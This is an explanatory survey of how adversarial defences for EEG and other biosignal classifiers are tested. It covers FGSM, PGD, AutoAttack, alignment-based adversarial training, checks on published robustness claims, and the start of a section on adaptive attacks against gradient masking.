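# Testing adversarial defences for EEG and other biosignal classifiers

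## EEG classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the claim a defence makes

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Machine-learning classifiers use these recordings to decide, for example, which hand a person imagines moving, which letter a paralysed patient wants to spell, or whether a driver is getting drowsy. Small, deliberately computed changes to the signal can make such classifiers err, and an input changed in this way is called an adversarial example. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, first demonstrated this for EEG, with changes that are barely visible when the altered recording is plotted over the original. The consequences depend on the device. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, mention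 spellers that output the wrong letters and awareness tests that lead to misdiagnosis.

A defence is a training method or an added component meant to keep the classifier's answer correct on adversarially perturbed inputs. The usual evidence for this claim is the classifier's accuracy under some attack. The strength of that evidence depends on the attack used, what the attacker knew and how large a change the test allowed. Altering the input is only one way to attack such a system. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes many others, from tampering with hardware to attacking cloud servers, and concludes that security research lags well behind the devices.

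### From electrodes to a decision

Researchers cut an EEG recording into trials, each covering up to a few seconds after a cue or stimulus. A trial is a matrix $X$ with $C$ rows, one per electrode (or channel), and $T$ columns, one per time sample. Dataset 2a of BCI Competition IV, which is often used in this literature, comes from nine people who imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue, with 144 trials per movement from each person. It has 22 channels sampled 250 times per second, so four seconds give 1,000 columns. The classifier therefore receives 22 × 1,000 = 22,000 numbers and returns one of four labels.

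A brain-computer interface (BCI) puts such a classifier between a person and a machine. *Transfer Learning for EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wu, Xu and Lu, 2020) describes the processing steps. After the EEG is recorded, a band-pass filter suppresses slow drift, eye blinks and muscle activity, and a spatial filter combines channels to make the wanted signal stand out from the noise. The next stage computes features, the classifier assigns a label, and a controller turns the label into a command for a device such as a wheelchair. The useful pattern in the signal depends on the task. Imagined hand movement affects the opposite half of the brain, and a rare stimulus produces a response called the P300 about 300 milliseconds later. A flickering light produces oscillations at its own frequency or multiples of it.

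The older way to build the classifier is to apply spatial filters and then a linear model. Common spatial patterns (CSP), a popular filtering method for motor imagery, finds weighted sums of channels whose variance differs most between two classes. The linear model then classifies each trial using the logarithm of each sum's variance over that trial. The variances and logarithms make the pipeline non-linear in the raw signal, even though its last step is linear.

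Convolutional neural networks learn the features and the decision together. EEGNet is a compact network built from depthwise and separable convolutions, which need far fewer parameters than ordinary ones. It has 1,676 parameters in the set-up of Chen and colleagues. DeepConvNet, which several EEG papers call DeepCNN, stacks more convolutional blocks and has 94,079 parameters in the same set-up. The related ShallowCNN is smaller, with 57,804 parameters, and its design is based on a variant of CSP. All three networks are differentiable from input to output, which gradient-based attacks rely on. Gradients can still be computed when the signal is first converted to a spectrogram. Zhang and Wu computed them through both CSP filtering and the Fourier transform, back to the EEG time series.

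### Euclidean alignment

EEG differs so much between people, and between sessions of one person, that a classifier trained on some subjects often does badly on the next. Euclidean alignment is a cheap remedy, and it will matter later because some defences build on it. For the $N$ trials of one subject or session, one computes the mean covariance matrix and multiplies every trial by its inverse square root:

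$$\bar R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}X_nX_n^{\top},\qquad \tilde X_n=\bar R^{-1/2}X_n .$$

The mean covariance of the aligned trials is then $\bar R^{-1/2}\,\bar R\,\bar R^{-1/2}=I$, the identity matrix, for every subject. The method uses no labels. Wu (2025), in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, recommends applying alignment after temporal filtering and before spatial filtering or the neural network. When Wu tested EEGNet on left-hand versus right-hand imagery from new subjects, it performed near chance with alignment but no band-pass filtering, and much better with filtering followed by alignment.

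In a robustness test, alignment is a linear map applied before the classifier. A perturbation $\delta$ added before alignment reaches the classifier as $\bar R^{-1/2}\delta$, which may be larger or smaller than $\delta$, so the same numerical limit on perturbation size is a different constraint before and after alignment.

### The attacker's problem

Let $f$ be the classifier, $y$ the true label and $\mathcal L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to $y$. The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that does the most damage:

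$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L\big(f(X+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry of $\delta$, so each of the 22,000 numbers may move up or down by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm, units and the processing stage at which it applies. Chen and colleagues, for instance, set it as a multiple of the signal's standard deviation. Zhang and Wu added their perturbation between preprocessing and classification because many systems send the preprocessed signal to a computer, a phone or the cloud at that point.

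Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, working mainly on images, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient:

$$X^{adv}=X+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X\mathcal L(f(X),y)\big).$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, moving each entry of the trial the full distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction in which the loss rises.

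Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. It starts from $X_0=X+\xi$, where $\xi$ is uniform random noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and repeats

$$X_i=\mathrm{Proj}_{X,\varepsilon}\Big(X_{i-1}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{X_{i-1}}\mathcal L(f(X_{i-1}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Under this norm the projection simply clips each entry back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. (The word "descent" is correct for the negative of the loss; the loss itself goes up.) Chen and colleagues tested with 20 steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which is enough for an entry to cross the whole permitted interval once.

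Both formulas contain the true label, which a real attacker may not have, so Zhang and Wu substituted the model's own prediction. Wu points out in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* that attacks of this kind need the complete trial before the computation can start, so nobody can run them live in this form. This limitation does not matter when testing a model on recorded data.

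A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 22,000 inputs, $s=\sum_i w_i x_i$, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Let the preprocessed signal have unit standard deviation, and let the maximum-norm bound $\varepsilon$ be 0.05 in the same units. An attacker who gives each $\delta_i$ the sign of $w_i$ gains 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 on each input. These gains add up, so the score moves by 22,000 × 0.0005 = 11. With random signs, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.0005 × √22,000, or about 0.07. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score roughly 150 times as far as the random one, although both are equally large at every electrode and every instant. If the inputs were independent, the score would vary between trials with a standard deviation of about 1.5, but real EEG samples are correlated,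 so this figure is only a rough guide.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the argument in general form. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, a perturbation of maximum norm $\varepsilon$ can move the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed. Because logistic regression is linear, FGSM finds the worst permitted perturbation for it exactly.

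The linear explanation fits deep networks less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined image classifiers and found significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind that explanation. A single gradient may therefore be unreliable for predicting how a network behaves at the edge of the perturbation budget, which is a good reason to prefer PGD. EEG networks are still more vulnerable to aligned perturbations than to random ones. On a version of the four-class imagery data with fewer time samples, Zhang and Wu measured 67% accuracy for EEGNet on clean trials, 66% with random noise of ±0.05 and 16% under their one-step attack with the same $\varepsilon$.

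### What the attacker knows

The gradient in these formulas belongs to the victim model, meaning the classifier under attack together with any defence attached to it. An attacker without the victim's parameters has to work around that. Zhang and Wu define three levels of access:

| Access | Architecture and parameters | Training data | Victim's responses to inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | not needed | not needed |
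| Grey-box | unknown | known | not needed |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown | observable |

A white-box attacker applies FGSM or PGD directly to the victim model. A grey-box attacker trains their own model, called a surrogate, on the victim's training data, then computes the perturbation on the surrogate and relies on it to work on the victim too. A black-box attacker must first create the surrogate's training set by feeding signals to the victim and recording its outputs. Few outsiders will have white-box access to a commercial headset, but its designer does, and one reason Zhang and Wu give for studying white-box attacks is that designers can use them to check the worst case.

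"Grey-box" has another meaning in work on input cleaning, which is often called purification and has been developed mostly on images. In *Purify++* (2023), the grey-box attacker has full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the cleaning step. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) calls the same attacker "preprocessor-blind" and ranks the attack as the weakest on its list. Usage varies within this literature. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) applies "grey-box" to any partial knowledge of the target, and *LightPure* (2024) also applies it to an attacker who knows both architectures but not the internal gradients.

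The grey-box attacker in an EEG paper lacks the classifier's weights, whereas the usual grey-box attacker in a purification paper has all of them but ignores the defence. Both attacks are transfer attacks, as *Purify++* acknowledges for its own version, because the perturbation comes from something other than the complete system under attack. A claim of grey-box robustness for an EEG cleaning method could refer to either attacker, and the two results are not comparable. Neither result predicts what happens once the attacker learns of the defence. In an image study, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an attack designed around the defence removed most of the grey-box robustness of two input transformations that need little computation.

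### The families of defence

Adversarial training fits the model to adversarial examples that an attack computes against it during training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a search for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

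The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from above; in practice FGSM or PGD solves it approximately.

Input cleaning means filtering, compressing or reconstructing the signal before classification to try to remove the perturbation. Detection flags trials that show signs of tampering. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies this approach to EEG. Randomisation adds noise or makes other random choices on each run, so that the attacker cannot predict the exact computation. Ensembles combine the outputs of several models, because a perturbation that fools one may not fool the others. Certification proves that no perturbation within a given budget changes the prediction for a given trial.

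Authors often combine these approaches. *SAFE* (2026), in its summary of earlier EEG work, lists one method that pairs adversarial training with detection and another, by Chen and colleagues, that aligns the trials before adversarial training. Unless a method has a certificate, the evidence for it is that somebody attacked it and the attack did not fully succeed.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

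Robust accuracy is the share of trials that the victim classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(X_n+\delta)=y_n\ \text{for all}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Experiments measure something weaker. An attack $A$ proposes one perturbation for each trial, and the experimenter counts the trials that the victim still gets right. A trial that withstands every permitted perturbation also withstands the one that $A$ found. Therefore

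$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\le \mathrm{Acc}_A(\varepsilon),$$

whatever the attack: accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The converse fails. A successful attack leaves behind an altered trial that anyone can check, both for its size and for the wrong label it receives. After an unsuccessful one, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be one that the attack missed, and the accuracy figure is the same either way.

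An attacker is allowed to leave a trial unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same trials. Published results can be quickly checked against this limit. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) present a small network for EEG spectrograms and average ten copies of it, each trained on a different split of the data. They report 88.2% accuracy on clean data and 99.9% to 100% under FGSM with $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.5. For DeepConvNet, they report 47.7% on clean data and 99.4% under attack at the smallest $\varepsilon$. They concede that the results may look unusually strong and credit the spectrograms, consistent training and averaging.

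None of those can lift a model's robust accuracy above its clean accuracy. The caption of one confusion matrix refers to a "Robust Model", which suggests that the high scores belong to a differently trained network. If that training used FGSM examples, the network may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation, which FGSM computes using the true label. Most of the ten averaged models may also have been trained on the test trials. If the two sets of figures describe one model on one set of trials, 99.9% is a valid upper bound but a useless one, because the clean score already limits robust accuracy to 88.2%.

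Researchers usually don't know how far an attack's figure lies above the true value. Mądry and colleagues wrote that one can "never be certain that a given attack finds the 'most adversarial' example". They gathered evidence that PGD comes close on image classifiers. When they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers. They acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated perturbations that do much more harm. The networks they tested also had no cleaning step or random component in front, either of which can make gradients far less useful to the attacker.

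If a trial counts as correct only when the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, adding attacks can lower the estimate of robust accuracy but never raise it. The estimate remains an upper bound however many attacks fail. A lower bound requires an argument that covers every permitted perturbation.

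## Tests with standard white-box attacks

Most published tests of EEG defences run FGSM, PGD or a similar attack without adapting it to the defence. The experimenter gives the attack full access to the victim model, picks a few values of ε and reports the accuracy that remains. A weak search can leave accuracy high, so a reader needs to know the number of steps, the number of random starts and the loss function as well as the accuracy.

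### The comparisons of 2022 and 2023

Early comparisons applied defences from computer vision to EEG. *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tested five adversarial-training methods on three large EEG datasets, with three popular classifiers and three white-box attacks. Li and colleagues judged plain adversarial training promising. Other versions add a regularisation term to the loss, such as a penalty when the output changes between a clean trial and its perturbed copy. These terms were developed for images, and Li and colleagues found that they do not generalise well to EEG.

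*Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023) compared the strengths and limits of several defence strategies. Later papers cite both studies for the same drawback, which is that defended networks often do worse on clean trials. This is a serious problem for a brain-computer interface, where clean accuracy may already be low. Research since then has mostly tried to remove this drawback.

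### Alignment before adversarial training

Chen and colleagues proposed alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT) in 2024. The procedure has four steps:

1. Apply Euclidean alignment to the training trials, separately for each subject or session.
2. Take a batch of aligned trials and compute adversarial examples against the current network with FGSM or PGD.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on these perturbed trials under their true labels, then return to step 2 with the next batch.
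4. At test time, align the incoming trials before classifying them.

The perturbations enter after alignment, so the network learns to withstand changes to the aligned signal. (An attack on the alignment step itself would be an adaptive attack.)

Chen and colleagues tested ABAT on five datasets of motor imagery and event-related potentials, with EEGNet, ShallowCNN and DeepCNN. They attacked the networks with FGSM, 20-step PGD and the AutoAttack package, and reported higher accuracy on both clean and attacked trials. In their explanation, alignment reduces the differences between sessions or subjects, and adversarial training makes the decision boundary more robust. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training trials. If the test session has shifted from those trials, the extra margin is in the wrong place and may only reduce accuracy. After alignment the two sets of trials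 overlap better, so the margin also protects the test trials.

Two later studies from the same research group provide a check on this explanation because they aligned the data for every network, defended or not. In *PAT*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the first 20% to 60% of one person's trials and averaged the results over three motor-imagery datasets. An aligned EEGNet with ordinary training reached 55.7% on clean trials and 24.0% under PGD. Three variants of adversarial training (TRADES, SCR and AWP) reached about 60% on clean trials and 45% to 46% under PGD. On the six-class dataset alone, clean accuracy was 38.6% with ordinary training and 47.7% with ABAT.

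Both sides of each comparison used alignment, so it cannot explain these differences, and adversarial training itself seems to have raised clean accuracy. The training sets were small, with between 32 and about 346 trials, and adding perturbed copies may have kept the networks from overfitting.

*SAFE* gives a different picture. There the networks learned from all subjects but one and then classified the trials of the person left out. Adversarial training used FGSM at 0.03 standard deviations. The table shows balanced accuracy on clean trials, in per cent:

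| Dataset | Classes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI1 (motor imagery) | 6 | 38.9 | 29.3 |
| MI2 (motor imagery) | 4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MI3 (motor imagery) | 2 | 77.5 | 74.9 |
| ERP1 (event-related potentials) | 2 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| ERP2 (event-related potentials) | 2 | 70.8 | 69.6 |

Clean accuracy fell on four of the five datasets, by almost ten points on MI1, even though every subject's trials had been aligned. The two studies differ in more than where their training data came from, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause. They show, however, that adversarial training after alignment doesn't always improve clean accuracy.

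### PAT and SAFE

Chen, Jia and Wu followed ABAT with a benchmark of alignment-based defences in 2025. PAT and SAFE extend the approach to cases where EEG recordings must stay private.

PAT, short for privacy-preserving adversarial transfer, starts from a model trained on other people's recordings, or from the recordings themselves with the identifying information masked. It then aligns a small set of labelled trials from the new user, adds copies with slightly rescaled amplitude, and trains adversarially on the result with ten-step PGD. Chen and colleagues also used PGD as the test attack, with ε set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 times each channel's standard deviation, and report the average over the three values.

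They tested PAT on the three imagery datasets and on datasets for seizure detection (NICU) and emotion recognition (SEED). The next table gives balanced accuracy (%) on NICU and SEED. A "centralised" source model learned from pooled data. For a "federated" source model, each person's data stayed in place and a server combined the separately trained networks.

| Dataset and source model | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | Ordinary fine-tuning, PGD | PAT, clean | PAT, PGD |
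|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICU, centralised | 85.0 | 56.6 | 86.8 | 78.7 |
| NICU, federated | 80.9 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| SEED, centralised | 61.0 | 26.7 | 62.0 | 38.2 |
| SEED, federated | 61.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 | 58.8 |

PAT did better than ordinary fine-tuning in every row, but much of the apparent robustness in the federated rows was there before any adversarial training. On SEED, ordinary fine-tuning from the federated model gave 54.1% accuracy under PGD, twice that of ordinary fine-tuning from the centralised model, while clean accuracy was almost the same for both.

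Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and standard deviation. The federated training calculated these statistics separately for each person, and the test recalculated them for every batch. That may have made the network more robust, or it may have made errors harder for PGD to find. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

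SAFE needs no labelled trials from the new user. It combines federated learning with three additions:

- batch normalisation that uses the statistics of the current batch, both in training and at test time;
- adversarial training with FGSM on each person's own data;
- adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the network's weights slightly in a harmful direction before each update, so that the solution does not depend on exact weights.

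All experiments used EEGNet. The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at ε = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. Two black-box attacks, Square Attack and RayS, used ε = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. *SAFE* does not report the number of steps or restarts for PGD.

The most informative of these results come from an ablation study, which adds or removes parts of the method one at a time. The figures below are balanced accuracies on MI1 in per cent, where guessing among six classes would give 16.7%. The paper averages over attacks and values of ε.

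| Additions to federated learning | Clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| Batch normalisation only | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 |
| Adversarial training only | 26.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Batch normalisation and adversarial training | 40.7 | 25.0 | 40.1 |
| All three | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 |

Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by more than nine points. Combined with batch normalisation, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points compared with normalisation alone. SAFE's high clean accuracy therefore comes mainly from the normalisation, which reduces differences between people much as alignment does, and its white-box robustness comes mainly from adversarial training.

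The row for normalisation alone also shows that the black-box scores are weak evidence of robustness here. That network kept 40.9% accuracy under black-box attacks but only 12.9% under white-box attacks, although the black-box budgets were as large or larger. Every perturbation that succeeds at a budget of 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1, so if the attacks acted on the same batches, the true robust accuracy at the black-box budgets was at most 12.9% on average, and the black-box attacks overestimated it by at least 28 points. *SAFE* describes the full method's loss under black-box attack as negligible, but a nearly undefended network did almost as well in the same test.

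### What FGSM alone leaves untested

In their June 2026 evaluation, Chowdhury and Hossain describe both FGSM and PGD attacks but present results only for FGSM. Their network's scores under attack are higher than its clean accuracy, so they cannot measure robustness. Even a plausible score from FGSM alone would be weak evidence of robustness.

FGSM's single full-size step is certain to be the worst case only if the network is linear. Otherwise, the loss may rise for a short distance along the gradient and then fall again, so the full step can miss an adversarial example that lies closer to the original trial. A first improvement that takes little compute is to try a tenth of the step, two tenths and so on up to the full step, and to count the trial as broken if any of these changes the label.

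In this case one can prove that FGSM missed most of the adversarial examples. The proposed network receives spectrogram images with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and the largest ε was 0.5. If ε applies to those values, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, because every pixel is within 0.5 of the middle of the range. The network must then give every trial the same label, which is right for a quarter of the trials when there are four equally frequent classes, as in the motor-imagery data.

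True robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is therefore at most 25% for any network, however it was trained. Accuracy under FGSM was still 99.94%. For at least about three quarters of the trials, FGSM failed to find an adversarial example even though setting every pixel to the same grey would have produced one.

Chowdhury and Hossain leave transfer and black-box attacks to future work. They also cite an earlier network that was adversarially trained on the same imagery dataset and reached 99.92% accuracy under FGSM. Evaluators should try a stronger attack before crediting the defence for a score like this.

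### Checking that an attack has converged

An attack has converged when more effort stops producing new errors. The simplest check is to run PGD with increasing numbers of steps, for example 20, 40, 100 and 400. If accuracy is still falling at the highest number, the attack has not converged.

The step size needs to vary too. PAT's training procedure takes ten steps of 0.005 within ε = 0.03, so an entry that starts at one end of the permitted interval can move by at most 0.05, while the other end is 0.06 away. With the same settings at ε = 0.05, it would only reach the middle. Short attacks make sense in training, where ten PGD steps already made PAT about 14 times slower than ordinary training, but a test runs only once and can use a longer attack.

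Running PGD for more steps does not help much if the step size is unsuitable. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps against adversarially trained image classifiers, using seven step sizes. Except in runs with extremely small steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, often below what a better step schedule reached. A flat loss curve can mean that the attack has stalled before reaching the highest loss it could.

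Random restarts are another check. Each one begins from a new point within the perturbation budget, and the trial counts as broken if any restart succeeds. Neither the ABAT nor the SAFE paper states how many restarts its PGD attack used. By contrast, one image defence was originally tested with a PGD variant that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%. Croce and Hein's attack package could not lower that figure, giving 52.84%.

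The loss function can stop an attack completely. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability computed from it. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_X \mathcal L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_X z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_X z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the true label, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is almost zero. The computer may round the result to exactly zero, and PGD then stops changing the input. Multiplying all raw scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any decisions. Croce and Hein found an image classifier whose gradients were almost all zero for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again.

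An alternative is the margin loss, $\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$, which becomes positive exactly when the label changes and whose gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. For a two-class EEG task, the cross-entropy gradient reduces to $-(1-p_y)\nabla_X(z_y-z_{\text{other}})$. It has the same signs as the margin-loss gradient, so PGD takes the same steps with either loss until rounding errors affect the gradient. With three or more classes, the two gradients can point in different directions.

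In Croce and Hein's experiments on 43 image classifiers, the choice of loss mattered more than the step schedule. With cross-entropy, replacing the best fixed-step version of PGD with their automatic version lowered average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0%. Switching the automatic version to the margin loss lowered it to 49.5%.

The remaining check is to increase the perturbation budget ε until accuracy reaches zero. EEG has no fixed range like that of pixel values, but the test trials supply a limit. If ε is at least as large as the greatest difference in any single entry between any two test trials, the attacker can replace any trial with any other. As long as the classifier predicts more than one label on the test set, the attacker can replace each trial with one whose predicted label is wrong for the original, so robust accuracy is exactly zero. An attack that leaves accuracy above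 zero at this budget has therefore missed adversarial examples that exist.

The white-box tests in the PAT and SAFE papers use perturbations of at most 0.05 standard deviations. This is a mild test on ERP1, where undefended federated learning still averaged 67.0% accuracy under the attacks, compared with 77.2% on clean trials, while SAFE averaged 75.1%. A working attack with a large enough budget would reduce both methods' accuracy to zero, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the attacker knows the true label and pushes the classifier away from it. Plotting accuracy against budget until it reaches zero would show how much more perturbation SAFE withstands.

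The same checks would help test the federated models in the PAT study. If accuracy on SEED stayed at 54.1% under longer PGD runs, more restarts and the margin loss, the robustness would look more genuine. A sharp drop would mean that the first attack was too weak.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the result would not depend on how carefully each experimenter tunes PGD. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings:

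- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps and adjusts their size itself. It starts with steps of 2ε and reviews its progress at set points, the first after 22 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss uses the same search but aims at particular wrong classes. It divides the gap between two raw scores by a spread of the scores, so rescaling them has no effect.
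- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The trial counts as broken if that perturbation fits within ε.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the input and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

The untargeted form of the ratio loss shows how the rescaling works:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}},$$

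where $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest score and $\pi_3$ the class with the third highest. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction equally. AutoAttack's targeted form also needs the fourth-highest score.

This is a problem for EEG, where many tasks have fewer than four classes. Three of SAFE's five datasets have only two, so neither form of the ratio loss is defined for them. Anyone who reports an AutoAttack score on such a task has to say what replaced this component, and the margin loss is a natural substitute. Square Attack could also be less efficient on EEG, because its square patches were designed for images, where neighbouring pixels are related. In an EEG matrix, neighbouring columns are successive moments, but neighbouring rows may be electrodes on different parts of the scalp.

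Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 image classifiers from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one of the 49 classifiers without a random component. The gap exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. One classifier kept 89.5% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% against Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. Another, trained on handwritten digits, kept 93.96% against AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was mathematically guaranteed to be at least 93.32%, so a stronger attack could have lowered the result by at most 0.64 points.

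These results on images show that AutoAttack is a much better default than a single run of PGD. It is still not tailored to the particular defence, and Croce and Hein propose it as a minimum test. All four of its attacks can do badly against a model that hides or distorts its gradients in an unusual way, whereas an adaptive attack could take that distortion into account.

### Scoring trial by trial

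Suppose ten trials are all correct before the attack, and three attacks run on each of them at the same ε. A tick means that the classifier still gives the right label:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
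| Attack C | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| All three | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 20% |

Each attack leaves 60%, and so do their average and their minimum. Yet only trials 9 and 10 withstand everything. For each of the other eight, somebody holds a permitted perturbation that produces a wrong label, so 60% cannot be the robust accuracy. With $K$ attacks that propose perturbations $\delta_{n,1},\dots,\delta_{n,K}$ for trial $n$, the right score is

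$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{joint}}(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1\big[f(X_n+\delta_{n,k})=y_n\big].$$

The product is 1 only if the label is right under every attack, which is how AutoAttack scores its four components. The effect is usually smaller than in the example, because the same trials tend to be vulnerable to several attacks. For one image classifier, accuracy was 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% under the four components separately, and 18.5% when an image counted as correct only if it was classified correctly under all four. The average of the four separate accuracies is 43%.

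The rule extends to restarts, step sizes and loss functions, which all count as further attacks. It also applies across budgets, because a perturbation that succeeds at ε = 0.01 is also allowed at 0.03 and 0.05. A trial broken at the smallest budget should therefore count as broken at the larger ones. If the unperturbed trial also counts as an attempt, accuracy under attack can never exceed clean accuracy or rise as ε grows.

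The white-box figures in SAFE's ablation are averages over three attacks and three budgets, with FGSM weighted as heavily as AutoAttack. PAT's figures are averages over three budgets. Neither average gives the robust accuracy at any one ε, and readers can't calculate the joint score from either, because that requires knowing which trials each attack succeeded on. Authors could publish whether the classifier was right on each trial under every attack and budget. Readers could then calculate the joint score, and later researchers could add a new attack without rerunning the old ones.

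## How an adaptive attack is built

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. For an adaptive attack, the evaluator studies the defence, works out why ordinary attacks fail on it, and changes the attack to suit. Researchers developed this method on image classifiers, and evaluators of biosignal classifiers borrow it. Apart from one speech example, the results below are for images. Most come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limit on the perturbation there is ε = 0.031 in the maximum norm, on pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

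### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking means that a defence leaves an attack no useful gradient to follow, although adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, under the conditions the defenders had set. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held.

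Athalye and colleagues found three causes, each with its own answer:

- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or point the wrong way. Rounding and JPEG compression have this effect, and so do numerical errors. The answer is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices on every run. A gradient from one run describes a computation that will probably never happen again. The answer is expectation over transformation (EOT).
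- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as a loop that cleans the input by repeated optimisation. The chain rule multiplies many factors together, and the product shrinks towards zero or grows out of control. The answer is to reparameterise the input.

To reparameterise, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the cleaning loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$ for every $z$. The attacker writes the input as $h(z)$ and searches over $z$, using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, where $f$ is the classifier. This gradient doesn't pass through the loop. For example, if the cleaning step replaces each image with the closest output of a generative network, the attacker can search directly among that network's outputs.

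### BPDA: a stand-in for the backward pass

Suppose an EEG defence rounds every preprocessed sample to the nearest multiple of 0.1 standard deviations. The rounding function is a staircase whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at the edges. The chain rule therefore gives a gradient of zero, and PGD never changes its starting input.

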